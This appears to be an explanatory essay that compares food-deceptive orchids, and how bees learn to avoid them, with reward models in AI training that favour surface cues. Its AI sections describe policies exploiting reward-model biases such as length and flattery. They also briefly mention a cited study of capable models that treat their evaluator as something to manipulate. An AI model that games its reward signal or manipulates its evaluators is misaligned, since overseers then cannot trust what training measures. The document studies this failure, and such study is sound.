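# Flowers that advertise food they do not give, as a model for AI training signals that reward surface cues

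## Deceptive flowers, reward models and the comparison between them

Food deception is a pollination strategy in which a flower signals food to a pollinator but provides none. It occurs in many plant families but is far more common in orchids than in any other. In machine learning, a reward model takes an answer from a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) and returns a number that predicts how well people would like that answer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that get high numbers.

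Deceptive flowers and reward models are comparable because both depend on a response to signals. A bee that lands on a bright, scented flower with no nectar may still carry off its pollen. When a reward model gives a high score to a long, neatly formatted but mistaken answer, it makes similar answers more likely. The word "reward" can confuse the comparison, because botanists use it for nectar, while in AI training it means a number. It is clearer to call what the insect seeks "nectar" or "food" and keep "reward" for AI training.

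### How an orchid uses an insect

Most flowering plants rely on animals, chiefly insects, to move pollen from the male organ of one flower to the female organ of another. Usually the insect comes to feed and picks up loose grains on its body. In orchids, the male and female organs form a single structure in the middle of the flower, the column, with the pollen-bearing anther at the top and a sticky receiving surface, the stigma, below it. The pollen grains clump into packets called pollinia, which connect directly or by a short stalk to a sticky pad (Cozzolino and Widmer, 2005, *Orchid diversity*). The pad sticks to a visiting insect, which carries off the whole assembly. If the insect then enters another flower of the same species, the pollinia can touch the stigma.

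In many orchids, the pollen packet comes away upright, at the wrong angle to touch a stigma, and only later bends into position. Darwin thought this delay guarded against self-pollination, since the insect has probably moved to another plant by then, and later experiments supported him. In the Eurasian lady's slipper, *Cypripedium calceolus*, the pollen is a sticky smear rather than a packet, according to Etl, Etl and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Cypripedium calceolus shares more floral scent compounds with co-flowering rewarding species*.

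Pollen packets may help explain why so many orchids get by without nectar. One visit can remove a flower's pollen and another can deliver it, so an insect has to be fooled only twice. Jersáková, Johnson and Kindlmann (2006), in *Mechanisms and evolution of deceptive pollination in orchids*, list this among several explanations, and find all of them hard to reconcile with how few visits deceptive orchids receive. The usual measure of pollination success is fruit set, the share of a plant's flowers that become fruit, and it tends to be lower for flowers without food. Ackerman, Phillips and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the various contrivances by which orchids are pollinated*, cite average pollination rates of 20.7% for orchids that offer no reward and 37.1% for those that do.

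Deceptive flowers may compensate with better seed. An insect that finds no food soon leaves, so it moves less pollen between flowers of the same plant. In two independent studies, adding nectar to the flowers of *Anacamptis morio*, a food-deceptive European orchid, increased pollination within the same plant. When Jersáková and colleagues reviewed the question, it was still unknown whether deceptive orchids in the wild cross-pollinate more than other orchids.

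### Kinds of deception

The German naturalist Christian Konrad Sprengel reported in 1793 that several orchids had no nectar and proposed, correctly, that they deceived their visitors. Darwin also found no nectar in many orchids, but he thought bees too intelligent to fall for "so gigantic an imposture" and suggested that the insects pierced the inner wall of the flower and drank fluid from behind it.

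Most of the orchids he had in mind practise what botanists now call generalised food deception. Their flowers share signals with many food-giving flowers but copy no particular species. Jersáková and colleagues list the usual signals: flower colour, scent, the shape of the flower cluster, markings that point towards nectar on other plants, hollow spurs like those that hold nectar on other plants, and small growths that look like pollen. These signals work on an insect's innate preferences, the responses to a cue that an animal shows before any experience with it. The visitors are often newly emerged insects, recent arrivals, or foragers whose usual flowers are running out. Many of these orchids bloom in early spring, when inexperienced bees are about.

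Floral mimicry is a narrower kind of deception, in which the flower resembles one particular food-giving species or group, called its model plant. The visitors are usually insects that have already found food in the model plant. Colour seems to matter most. In a study of the South African orchid *Disa pulchra*, long-tongued flies came to artificial flowers that had the model plant's colour but no scent.

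Establishing mimicry takes more than a resemblance that humans can see. Schiestl (2005), in *On the success of a swindle*, lists what must be shown: that mimic and model grow in the same place and flower at the same time, that the mimic is rarer, that pollinators at first fail to tell them apart, and that the mimic does better where the model is present. The last is hard to prove, because any patch of food-giving flowers may attract insects to the area and help its neighbours, whatever they look like. When Schiestl wrote, few food-deceptive orchids had been shown to meet all these conditions. The two strategies are also hard to separate in practice, since some orchids roughly resemble a whole set of similar species, which Etl and colleagues call "guild mimicry" and describe as an intermediate form.

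Sexually deceptive flowers imitate the mating signals of female insects, and males pollinate them while courting them or trying to mate with them. The main attractant is scent. The Australian orchid *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* attracts male wasps with a single compound that the female wasp also produces, and its flower can release a hundred times as much of it as she does. Because mating signals differ between insect species, a sexually deceptive orchid typically has one known pollinator, whereas food-deceptive orchids tend to have more. *Floral Chemical Variability and Colour Polymorphism in the Food-Deceptive Orchid Anacamptis longicornu* (De Agostini, Robustelli della Cuna and colleagues, 2026) describes a corresponding difference in the flowers themselves. The scent of a sexually deceptive flower is tied to one insect's pheromone, while the form and scent of a food-deceptive flower are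 free to vary around what food-giving flowers generally have.

A few orchids use other lures. Some resemble the dung, carrion or fungi where flies lay their eggs, and a handful in the genera *Oncidium* and *Tolumnia* may provoke territorial bees into attacking their flowers when the wind shakes them.

### How many orchids deceive

The best current count comes from Ackerman and colleagues' database, which draws on 1,211 publications and covers 2,921 species, about a tenth of the orchid family. Among the species whose means of attraction is known, 1,112 (54%) offer pollinators a reward and 951 (46%) deceive them. Of the deceivers, 60% use food deception, 38% use sexual deception and about 1% imitate egg-laying sites. Most of the food deception is generalised.

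Many papers nevertheless say that one third of orchids are deceptive. The figure goes back at least to a 1966 book by van der Pijl and Dodson, who classed 33% of orchids as nectarless. Later estimates ranged from 25% (in 1993) to 36% (in 2011). *Rewardlessness in orchids* (2020) traced the figure back through chains of citations and found very little data behind it. Papers also differed on what the figure covered. Schiestl applied it to food deception alone, which came to some 10,000 species. A year later Jersáková and colleagues applied it to deception of every kind and got 6,500 to 9,000. Etl and colleagues still repeat "a third" in 2025, one sentence before they quote the 60% and 38% from Ackerman's database. Coimbra, Pereira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *Colors for Resources*, use 46% instead.

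The newer figure rests on many more species, but they are not a representative sample of the family. About 72% of orchid species grow on other plants, but only about half of those in the database do. Most orchids that grow on other plants give food, so the newer figure probably overstates how common deception is. The share of sexually deceptive species is also uncertain, because a single genus, *Ophrys*, supplies 55% of those with known pollinators, and botanists disagree about whether it contains ten species or 353. On the other hand, the share may be too low, because botanists have pollinator records for only ten of the 1,158 species in the tropical American genus *Lepanthes*, and all ten are sexually deceptive.

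The figure also depends on what counts as food. Sensitive instruments now find traces of sugar in some orchids thought to be empty. Ackerman and colleagues counted such traces as food, though a large bee may barely benefit from them. The 46% is a share of the species studied, under this definition, and the share in the whole family is unknown.

### How a reward model is made and used

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. This teaches it facts but not how to answer people well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continues a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to text about senators, executive orders and a treaty on plant varieties. Developers correct this partly by training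 the model on examples of good answers. But nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and writing examples is slow. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people's choices between answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student asking how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology, an explanation and a new date. The other advises the student to say that they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. A person marks the polite answer as better, and the pair goes into a dataset with many others.

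The next task is to turn choices into scores. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its output changed from words to a single number. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians used for comparisons long before there were chatbots:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B)

The sigmoid is the function 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose answer A scores one point more than answer B. Then

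sigmoid(1) = 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73

and the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Only the gap matters. Scores of 103 and 102 yield the same 73% as scores of 3 and 2, so a score means nothing except beside another score for the same question.

Fitting the model means adjusting its internal numbers until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made. The standard penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that doing this over the dataset is ordinary logistic regression on differences in score.

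The procedure does not record why a person preferred an answer. If thorough answers tend to win, and thorough answers tend to be long, a reward model that gives longer answers higher scores will also predict the choices fairly well. Length is then a surface cue, a feature that is easy to detect and usually goes with what the receiver wants, but is not the thing itself. Experiments that change one such feature at a time have found reward models that overvalue it. The choices also have faults. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgements made under instructions and time pressure, and notes that a labeller may favour a confident answer that is wrong. The formula also assumes that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will generally prefer A to C, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists among the assumptions that fail in practice.

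With the reward model in hand, developers go back to the language model, which they now call the policy. It writes answers to a stock of questions, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to itself this can go too far, so the usual recipe subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started with. A number β sets how heavy the penalty is. Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution to this trade-off:

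new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

Suppose two answers were equally likely before training, and A again scores one point higher than B. If β is 1, the trained policy gives A about 2.7 times as often as B, matching the 73-to-27 split among people. If β is 0.1, it gives A about 22,000 times as often. Real training only approximates this solution, but it is why a slight error in the scores can matter so much. When the reward model wrongly favors an answer by a margin that would still leave people choosing the other a quarter of the time, the policy can come to give the favored answer almost every time.

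RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT, and Lambert now treats it as one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly check automatically whether the final answer is correct or the program passes its tests. They also use other AI models to make some of the comparisons that people used to make. Learned scores remain important for qualities no program can check, such as tone, helpfulness and style.

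### The proposed correspondence

Set beside each other, the two systems line up like this.

| Part in the comparison | Deceptive flower | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What carries the signal | The flower | The policy's answer |
| How the receiver reacts | The pollinator's response | The reward-model score |
| What the signal usually goes with | Nectar | Real quality |
| How success spreads | Pollen transfer | Reinforcement |

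Reinforcement, which makes high-scoring answers more likely, corresponds to pollen transfer because both depend only on the response to the flower or answer. Pollen moves when the insect visits, whether or not the flower has nectar, and the policy changes when the score is high, whether or not the answer makes sense. The surface cues are colours and scents in flowers, and features such as length, formatting, jargon and flattery in answers.

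The comparison does not require a plan on either side, although the word "deception" can suggest one. Orchids whose flowers happened to draw more visits from bees left more offspring, and their colours and scents became common. A training algorithm raises the probability of outputs that scored well. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that training drifts towards superficial features because these are easier to produce than better reasoning. They also discuss capable models that come to treat the evaluator as something to manipulate, but the table does not depend on this further claim.

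The parallel between deceptive flowers and reward models is still a proposal, and individual cases can count against it. If bees visited a deceptive orchid for some food that botanists had overlooked, the orchid would be a poor example of a flower that advertises food it doesn't provide. If a reward model's preference for long answers vanished once the content was held equal, length would be a reliable sign of quality, so the parallel would fail there. Biologists have theories about why receivers prefer certain signals, and computer scientists have theories about why a proxy measure fails when it is optimized, but the cases need to be established first.

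## Orchids of several colours and bees that learn to avoid them

A flower without nectar depends on bees that land before they know it is empty. Bees prefer certain colours even before they have fed from any flower, which helps the plant, but they quickly learn to avoid empty flowers. Some food-deceptive orchids come in several colours, and biologists have argued since the 1970s about whether that variety slows the learning.

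### What bees prefer before and after feeding

Researchers have to raise a bee out of sight of flowers to learn what it prefers without experience. For *The Adaptive Significance of Sensory Bias in a Foraging Context* (2007), Raine and Chittka caught queens of the bumblebee *Bombus terrestris* near Würzburg in Germany and reared nine colonies from them in the dark. The workers first drank sugar water from 16 colourless plastic squares. The researchers then put out eight violet squares and eight blue ones, all empty, and recorded where each bee landed.

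The 101 bees made 1,652 choices and leaned slightly towards violet. In the colony with the strongest leaning, the median bee chose violet 63.6% of the time. In the colony with the weakest it was 47.7%, close to no preference at all. (Violet and blue are human names. Bees see ultraviolet, blue and green, and the violet squares stimulated their ultraviolet and blue receptors about equally.)

The same colonies then spent four weeks outdoors, where observers weighed bees as they left and returned to the nest on 537 trips. Colonies with a stronger inborn preference for violet brought in nectar faster, and the one with the strongest preference collected 41% more than the one with the weakest. Raine and Chittka attribute this to violet flowers being the best source of sugar in the area, on average 2.3 times as productive as blue ones.

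The evidence for this is weaker than the 41% suggests. The correlation rests on nine colonies and is barely significant (p = 0.045). An earlier trial with five colonies showed a correlation in the same direction, but it was not significant. Violet flowers also average more sugar than blue ones only because of one species, Himalayan balsam. In the published table of 63 species, it produces 11,312 micrograms of sugar in 24 hours, seven times as much as the next violet flower. Without it, the violet average falls from about 1,220 micrograms to about 450, below the 535 for blue. Another violet flower in the table, the food-deceptive orchid *Dactylorhiza majalis*, produces no sugar.

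Violet flowers still make nectar, even though inexperienced bees are drawn to violet anyway. Raine and Chittka's explanation is that bees rely on inborn preferences mostly during their first few trips. A bee visits hundreds or thousands of flowers a day, so nearly all the visits a plant receives come from bees that have some idea where the food is.

Experience quickly overrides bees' initial colour preferences. In *Foraging choices of bumblebees on equally rewarding artificial flowers of different colors*, bumblebees preferred blue during their first three visits. Later, the bees that settled on a favourite split almost evenly between blue (38%), green (32%) and white (30%). A brief experience of feeding reversed the initial colour preference of Asian giant honeybees, according to *Colour preference and foraging constancy in the Asian giant honeybee Apis dorsata* (2026).

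An experienced bee can still act on its inborn colour preference when it meets a colour unlike any it has fed from. Gumbert (2000), in *Color choices by bumble bees (Bombus terrestris)*, trained bumblebees extensively on one colour and then offered them artificial flowers in other colours. If some of the new colours resembled the trained one, the bees chose by resemblance, even when they could tell the colours apart. Psychologists call this extension of learning to similar signals generalisation. If all the new colours were very different from the trained one, the bees chose much as inexperienced bees do.

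An inborn preference may have evolved because it led insects to food, as Raine and Chittka propose for violet, or it may be older than flowers. Schiestl and Johnson (2013), in *Pollinator-mediated evolution of floral signals*, distinguish these possibilities and use the term "receiver bias" only for preferences that arose in some other context. Insects could see ultraviolet, blue and green long before flowers existed, so flower colours evolved to suit insects' existing vision.

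### The elder-flowered orchid and Heinrich's hypothesis

*Dactylorhiza sambucina*, the elder-flowered orchid, grows in European meadows and blooms in spring. Each plant has a dense spike of ten to twenty flowers, either all yellow or all purple, and each flower has an empty spur 10 to 15 millimetres long. The main visitors are bumblebee queens that have just emerged for the year. Yellow and purple plants often grow side by side and are alike in height, leaves, flower size and, as far as anyone knows, scent. Jersáková, Kindlmann and Renner (2006), in *Is the colour dimorphism in Dactylorhiza sambucina maintained by differential seed viability*, cite a survey in which fruit set averaged 17% and ranged from 2% to 56%.

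The two colours are puzzling because if bees liked yellow even slightly better, yellow plants should leave more offspring and eventually replace the purple ones. In 1975, the biologist Bernd Heinrich published a hypothesis that could explain why both colours persist. A bee that finds nothing in a yellow flower learns to avoid yellow flowers, but not purple ones. The more the flowers vary, the longer the bee takes to learn that none of them has food.

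Botanists have drawn two predictions from this idea. First, plants of the rarer colour should do better than their neighbours, because fewer bees have learned to avoid them. This effect, called negative frequency dependence, would keep both colours in the meadow. Second, a mixed meadow should receive more visits in total than a meadow of one colour.

The rarer colour can get more visits per plant without the meadow getting more visits overall. Suppose a meadow has 90 yellow orchids and 10 purple ones, and bees switch to the other colour after every empty flower. Of 100 visits, 50 go to each colour, so each yellow plant gets about 0.56 visits and each purple plant gets 5, nine times as many. The meadow would get more than 100 visits only if the mixture also made bees stay longer or attracted more of them.

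Smithson and Macnair (1997), in *Negative frequency-dependent selection by pollinators on artificial flowers without rewards*, let captive bumblebees search artificial flowers that held no food. After visiting an empty flower, the bees tended to switch to one of a different colour. Once they found food, they stayed with the colour that had provided it. The switching favoured rare colours, but a greater variety of colours did not increase the total number of visits.

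### How bees learn to avoid a colour

The most detailed test of this learning, in *A cognitive analysis of deceptive pollination* (Aguiar, Giurfa and Sazima, 2020), used the stingless bee *Scaptotrigona* aff. *depilis* in Brazil. This species visits *Ionopsis utricularioides*, a food-deceptive orchid whose flowers range from white to purple, and the researchers took their test colours from those flowers. A bee that never finds food soon gives up, so they gave the bees food on a colour that the orchid does not have.

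In the first experiment, 70 bees began with a choice between a white and a purple artificial flower. They showed no preference, with 53% choosing white. Each bee then trained on three grey flowers that held sugar water and three flowers of another colour that held plain water. The plain-water flowers were white for half of the bees and purple for the rest. By the last of ten recorded choices, nearly every bee flew straight to a grey flower.

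Next, the researchers removed all the flowers and gave each bee one more choice, between two flowers that both held plain water. Some bees chose between grey and the colour they had not yet met in training, and 29 of 34 chose grey, so they had learned which colour held food. The others chose between the colour they had found empty and the new one. Of 18 bees that had found white flowers empty, 14 went to purple, and of 18 that had found purple flowers empty, 15 went to white. So the bees had learned to avoid a particular colour as well as to seek grey. When grey was absent, they chose the colour they had no bad experience of, although it was also empty.

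The second experiment, with 93 new bees, added lilac. According to a standard model of bee vision, lilac lies between white and purple and is hard for a bee to tell from either. Training went as before, with white, lilac or purple as the colour without food. Afterwards, 16 bees from each group chose among all three colours.

| Colour without food in training | Chose white | Chose lilac | Chose purple |
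|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Lilac | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Purple | 11 | 3 | 2 |

Bees that had found white flowers empty mostly skipped lilac too and went to purple, while bees that had found purple empty went to white. A preference for novelty cannot explain these choices, because lilac and the colour at the far end were both new to the bees. Generalisation can explain them, since the bees extended their avoidance to lilac, which resembled the colour they knew, but not to the less similar colour.

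The lilac row is harder to interpret because choices of 6, 6 and 4 are consistent with two explanations. The bees may have learned to avoid lilac and extended that avoidance equally to white and purple, or they may have learned nothing about lilac in particular. The test recorded one forced choice per bee, so it cannot show whether the bees were reluctant to land on any of the three colours.

In natural populations, this kind of generalisation should work against intermediate colours, since a bee that finds no food in flowers of either extreme will also avoid those in the middle. Over many generations, the plants might separate into two distinct colours, like those of the elder-flowered orchid. The flowers of *Ionopsis*, however, still range continuously from white to purple.

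A third experiment measured how long bees keep trying flowers that hold no food. Each bee fed ten times from uncoloured flowers, then found the same patch coloured and holding only water. In a patch of one colour, bees tried 2.6 flowers on average and gave up after 26 seconds. With white and purple flowers mixed, they tried 5.2 and stayed for 110 seconds. With all three colours, they tried 4.3 and stayed for 63 seconds, which was not reliably different from the two-colour patch. This fits Heinrich's prediction for a single bee, and it suggests that variety can increase the total number of visits. But these bees had just fed ten times in the same spot, so they had more reason to keep looking than a queen in a meadow of orchids that have never fed her.

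Even so, most bees gave up on a patch of one colour after two or three flowers. A reward model that stays fixed during training, by contrast, keeps giving the same answer the same score.

### Whether the rarer colour does better

Gigord, Macnair and Smithson (2001), in *Negative frequency-dependent selection maintains a dramatic flower color polymorphism*, took the question outdoors. They set out potted elder-flowered orchids in groups with different proportions of yellow and purple, and compared the two colours within each group with this measure:

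relative success of yellow = 2 × Y / (Y + P)

Y and P are the average success of a yellow and a purple plant, for example the share of flowers that set fruit. If 30% of yellow flowers and 20% of purple flowers set fruit, the result is 2 × 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 1.2. A result above 1 means yellow is doing better. Under negative frequency dependence, the result falls as yellow becomes more common. When it reaches 1, neither colour gains on the other.

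Gigord and colleagues found that yellow orchids did better where they were rare and worse where they were common. Measured by fruit set, the two colours did equally well when 61% of the plants were yellow. The average in 174 wild populations was 53% yellow, which they took as a good match. They suggested that an inborn preference for yellow in bees might explain why this balance point was above 50%.

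An average over many meadows is a weak test, though. If bees pushed every meadow towards 61%, most meadows should be near that figure, and many are not. Jersáková and colleagues mention 17 populations in western Germany with no purple plants, while the 22 populations they studied in the Czech Republic averaged two-thirds purple.

The share of yellow plants in those Czech populations ranged from 7% to 65%, so the researchers could test whether a colour did better when it was rare. In most populations they examined 25 plants of each colour and counted the pollen packets removed and the flowers that had received pollen. Neither count depended on how common the colour was, except in the population with 7% yellow plants, where yellow plants exported more pollen than purple ones. In earlier surveys of the same species, seventeen populations in southern France showed a weak advantage for the rarer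 colour, mainly because of four populations where purple plants made up less than a tenth. Three populations in Italy showed no advantage.

Jersáková and colleagues conclude that the advantage is easiest to detect when one colour is very rare. Simple arithmetic supports them. If bees strictly alternate between colours, a colour that makes up 10% of the plants does nine times as well as the other, but at 40% it does only one and a half times as well. Differences in weather, soil and the number of bees could easily hide an effect of that size. The advantage could also be too weak in most meadows to matter much.

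The same researchers found another possible reason for the mixture, unrelated to bees. When they pollinated flowers by hand, purple plants produced about 2.6 times as much seed by weight per capsule as yellow plants. After three months in culture, none of the seeds from yellow mothers had germinated. Such a handicap could limit the number of yellow plants even if bees preferred them. This explanation is tentative, because orchid seeds may behave differently in soil than in a laboratory.

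Studies of three other orchids, *Tolumnia variegata*, *Psychilis monensis* and *Dactylorhiza maculata*, found no sign that rarity helped. *More Than Color* (2026) reports that white plants of the pyramidal orchid, *Anacamptis pyramidalis*, were less common than pink ones at two Italian sites and set more fruit at both. This fits negative frequency dependence, but also a simple preference for white. Separating the two explanations would require a site where white is more common. Schiestl and Johnson call the evidence equivocal.

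*Negative frequency-dependent selection through pollen export* (McCarren, Saltini and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies of any plant to show directly that a rarer flower form has an advantage. The flowers it studied have their reproductive parts turned to the left or to the right, so the mechanism is different from bees avoiding a colour. The rarer form exported more pollen, an advantage that counting only seeds would have missed. Orchid studies that measure only fruit could miss a similar advantage.

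The other prediction, that mixed populations receive more visits, has less support. For *Do rewardless orchids show a positive relationship between phenotypic diversity and reproductive success?*, Smithson, Juillet and colleagues (2007) placed groups of 30 potted elder-flowered orchids at 21 sites on a limestone plateau in southern France. Seven groups were all yellow, seven all purple and seven half and half. After nine days, the yellow groups had lost the most pollen packets and the purple groups the fewest, with the mixed groups in between. If variety kept bees searching for longer, the mixed groups should have lost the most. Fruit set did not differ significantly among the three kinds of group, but with only six or seven groups of each (one purple group was lost to hot weather), a modest difference could have gone undetected.

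Their survey of 52 wild populations agreed with the experiment. Pollen removal, pollen receipt and fruit set all rose steadily with the share of yellow plants, rather than peaking where the colours were evenly mixed. That share accounted for roughly a third of the variation between populations.

Three of the researchers behind this experiment, Smithson, Macnair and Gigord, had also worked on the 2001 study, and they see no contradiction. They suggest that yellow flowers draw more bees to a meadow from a distance, and that each bee, once there, may still switch between colours in a way that favours the rarer one. The number of bees that arrive would then matter more for the population than the number of flowers each bee tries. This could also explain why mixed colours doubled the number of visits in the Brazilian experiment but not in France. Aguiar and colleagues tested one bee at a time,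 so the number of arrivals could not vary. Smithson and colleagues inferred the extra bees from missing pollen and did not count them.

### What keeps the deception going

If bees learn to avoid empty flowers within a few visits, the plants need a supply of bees that have not yet learned. One example is *Calypso bulbosa*, a small northern orchid with a single flower. In north-eastern Finland it flowers in late May and June, when the only bumblebees about are queens. For *Pollinator Behaviour on a Food-Deceptive Orchid Calypso bulbosa and Coflowering Species* (2015), Tuomi, Lämsä and colleagues checked queens for *Calypso* pollen on cold days, when the bees sat almost motionless on willow catkins. Of 812 queens, 7.1% carried some. The share was 27% in *Bombus pratorum* and under 1% in *Bombus jonellus*. Queens that the team watched at the orchids usually tried one to three flowers and then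 flew off.

One or two mistakes per queen seem to be enough for high fruit set. Fruit set in ten populations in the area averaged 60% over three years, nearly three times the average pollination rate of 20.7% for orchids without food. It varied from 20% to almost 100% between years, and adding pollen by hand usually raised it, so the plants often received too few visits. Inexperience may not fully explain the bees' visits. For two to eight days each year, after the willows finish and before the bilberries open, *Calypso* is the only plant in flower there, so even experienced bees would have little else to visit.

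The elder-flowered orchid produces no nectar. *Effect of nectar supplementation on male and female components of pollination success* (2008) reports that when researchers added artificial nectar to the flowers to measure how this lack affects pollination, a larger share of them received pollen, whatever their colour.

Rarity should also help deceptive orchids, because a bee that meets few of them among many rewarding flowers has less opportunity and less reason to learn the difference. The evidence is mixed. In the Czech meadows, purple plants exported less pollen where elder-flowered orchids grew more densely. An earlier study in Germany found the reverse, perhaps because a dense patch is visible from further away. Wróblewska, Ostrowiecka and colleagues (*What are the drivers of female success in food-deceptive orchids?*, 2024) followed three related species in nine Polish populations for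 two years each. Crowding lowered the number of fruits in *Dactylorhiza majalis* and raised it in *Dactylorhiza incarnata*.

Neighbouring plants that do give food can help or hurt an orchid that gives none. They may bring insects into the area, some of which then try the orchid, which botanists call the magnet effect. They may also keep the insects busy with their own flowers. Schiestl cites a clear case of each. *Anacamptis morio* in Sweden did better among food-giving plants, while a *Dactylorhiza* in Finland did better where such plants were few.

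The Polish study suggests that most neighbours neither raise nor lower the orchids' fruit set. Up to 18 food-giving species flowered alongside the orchids in a population, but only a few had a measurable effect. *Dactylorhiza majalis* set more fruit when it bloomed at the same time as water avens, and less where red clover and ragged robin were coming into flower as its own season ended. No neighbour made a difference for *Dactylorhiza fuchsii*. With so many species to test, a few such links could arise by chance, and nobody assigned the neighbours at random.

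Tuomi and colleagues think that distance determines whether other plants help or harm the orchid. Willows bring queens into the region, but most grow fifty to several hundred metres from *Calypso*, which grows in shady forest with little competition close by. Distance would explain why the Swedish and Finnish results differ if the helpful plants in one case were farther away than the harmful plants in the other. The Finnish observations cannot establish this without comparable forests that have no willows within reach.

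### Why yellow orchids attract more bees

Gigord and colleagues suggested that bees might have an inborn preference for yellow. Smithson and colleagues offered the same explanation for their results, and added that yellow might be easier to see. Neither study could tell an inborn preference from a learned one, because both used wild bees with unknown histories. The Brazilian bees came from established outdoor hives, so their initial indifference to white and purple also does not show what a newly emerged bee would choose. Among the bumblebee experiments, Raine and Chittka's addresses the question most directly, because their workers had never seen a coloured flower.

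Their result is hard to explain by an inborn preference for yellow. *Bombus terrestris*, one of the two main visitors of the elder-flowered orchid in France, leans towards violet and blue wherever it lives. Jersáková and colleagues measured the light reflected by the orchid's petals and calculated how it would look to this bumblebee. The purple flowers fall in the bee's blue range and the yellow ones in its blue-green range, so inborn preference alone should lead it to choose purple.

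The same measurements make visibility a more plausible explanation. Yellow flowers contrast more strongly with green leaves than purple ones do (0.25 against 0.18 on the scale used for bee vision). But purple flowers stand out slightly more on a second measure, which uses only the bee's green receptor.

The remaining possible explanation is learning. A queen that has already fed from yellow flowers might generalise to yellow orchids, much as Gumbert's bees chose colours that resembled the one they had trained on. The Czech data are evidence against this, since yellow orchids exported less pollen, relative to purple ones, where yellow food plants were abundant. About half of those plants were cowslips, which a bumblebee can easily tell from the orchid by colour. If queens reared in the dark and then offered both colours of the orchid against grass still flew to yellow, learning could not be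 the reason.

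## Donkey orchids that resemble pea flowers in ultraviolet light

The winter donkey orchid, *Diuris brumalis*, mimics native peas of the genus *Daviesia*, whereas the elder-flowered orchid resembles no particular plant. The donkey orchid grows in the Darling Range near Perth, in Western Australia, and carries three to fifteen yellow-brown flowers in July and August, the southern winter. Its flowers contain no nectar, but those of the peas do. The peas' main visitors include solitary bees of the genus *Trichocolletes*, which rarely feed on anything else.

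A pea flower has one broad upright petal, the standard, above two wing petals and a keel that encloses the stamens. The orchid has similarly shaped parts in the same places. It also has two large outer petals, the donkey's ears, which have no counterpart in the pea flower. The orchid flower is about three times as big as the pea flower.

### What the bees do at the orchid

Scaccabarozzi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2018), in *Masquerading as pea plants*, tested whether the bees mistake the orchid for a pea. Scaccabarozzi's doctoral thesis (2019), *Pollination Ecology and Pollination Evolutionary Processes with Relevance in Ecosystem Restoration*, gives the full figures. The team put cut orchids in vials one or two metres from flowering peas and filmed them in 191 sessions of 15 minutes. Of the 132 insects that came, 102 were *Trichocolletes* and 25 were honeybees, which are not native to Australia.

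About three quarters of the *Trichocolletes* landed on the orchid. Of those, 81% pushed at its lip with their legs or abdomen, as they do to open the keel of a pea flower. Nobody had recorded them doing this on any plant other than peas, so it is good evidence that they mistook the orchid for one. The bees landed more readily on the peas (91% on one species and 100% on another), but most of those that did not land on the orchid were males looking for females, which they also do around pea bushes.

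The orchid gains little from the resemblance. At 18 sites, fruit set averaged 2.7% where *Daviesia* grew and 0.8% where it did not, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). Bees removed about the same share of pollen packets whether or not the peas were present. Both measures rose with the number of *Daviesia* flowers, as mimicry predicts, but they would also rise if the peas simply drew more bees to the area. A study of plant communities in South Australia, *Orchid fruiting success is unrelated to surrounding floral resources*, found no such link.

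### How researchers compare colours for a bee

To a human, the orchid and the peas are both yellow and brown, but a bee sees them differently. A honeybee's ultraviolet, blue and green receptors are most sensitive to wavelengths of 344, 436 and 544 nanometres (Hempel de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel, 2014, *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee*). The bee's brain then compares the receptors' signals by subtracting one from another, much as a human brain does.

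Botanists usually model this with the colour hexagon. They measure how much light a petal reflects at each wavelength, then calculate how much of that light each receptor would absorb in daylight. The model converts each amount into an excitation between 0 and 1, scaled so that green leaves give 0.5 in all three receptors. The petal's contrast with the leaves in each receptor is the difference between its excitation and 0.5.

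*Mimicking orchids lure bees from afar with exaggerated ultraviolet signals* (Scaccabarozzi, Lunau and colleagues, 2023) reports these averages, from measurements of six flowers, for the orchid and for *Daviesia decurrens*, one of the plants it mimics. The middle row is for orchid petals coated with an ultraviolet filter, which the team used in its experiments.

| Petal | Ultraviolet | Blue | Green |
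|---|---|---|---|
| Orchid, outer petal | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Orchid, outer petal with filter | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Pea, standard petal | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The three excitations then give a point on a flat map:

x = 0.87 × (green − ultraviolet)

y = blue − (ultraviolet + green) / 2

The orchid's outer petal is at (−0.12, −0.28) and the pea's standard is at (−0.28, −0.22), about 0.17 units apart. *Floral Reward, Advertisement and Attractiveness to Honey Bees in Dioecious Salix caprea* cites experiments in which bees had trouble distinguishing colours less than 0.05 units apart and easily distinguished those 0.10 or more apart. *Green flowers need yellow to get noticed in a green world* puts the threshold at 0.11.

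By this measure a bee should be able to tell the two petals apart. The flowers are closer when the measure is averaged over all their parts, as the 2018 study did for three species of *Daviesia*. The orchid was 0.05 and 0.06 units from two of them but 0.12 from *Daviesia decurrens*. Scaccabarozzi's thesis concludes that bees could often distinguish the orchid from its model plants by colour. The 2023 paper overstates the similarity when it describes the orchid and *Daviesia decurrens* as hard for the bee to distinguish, citing the same work for a difference of less than 0.06.

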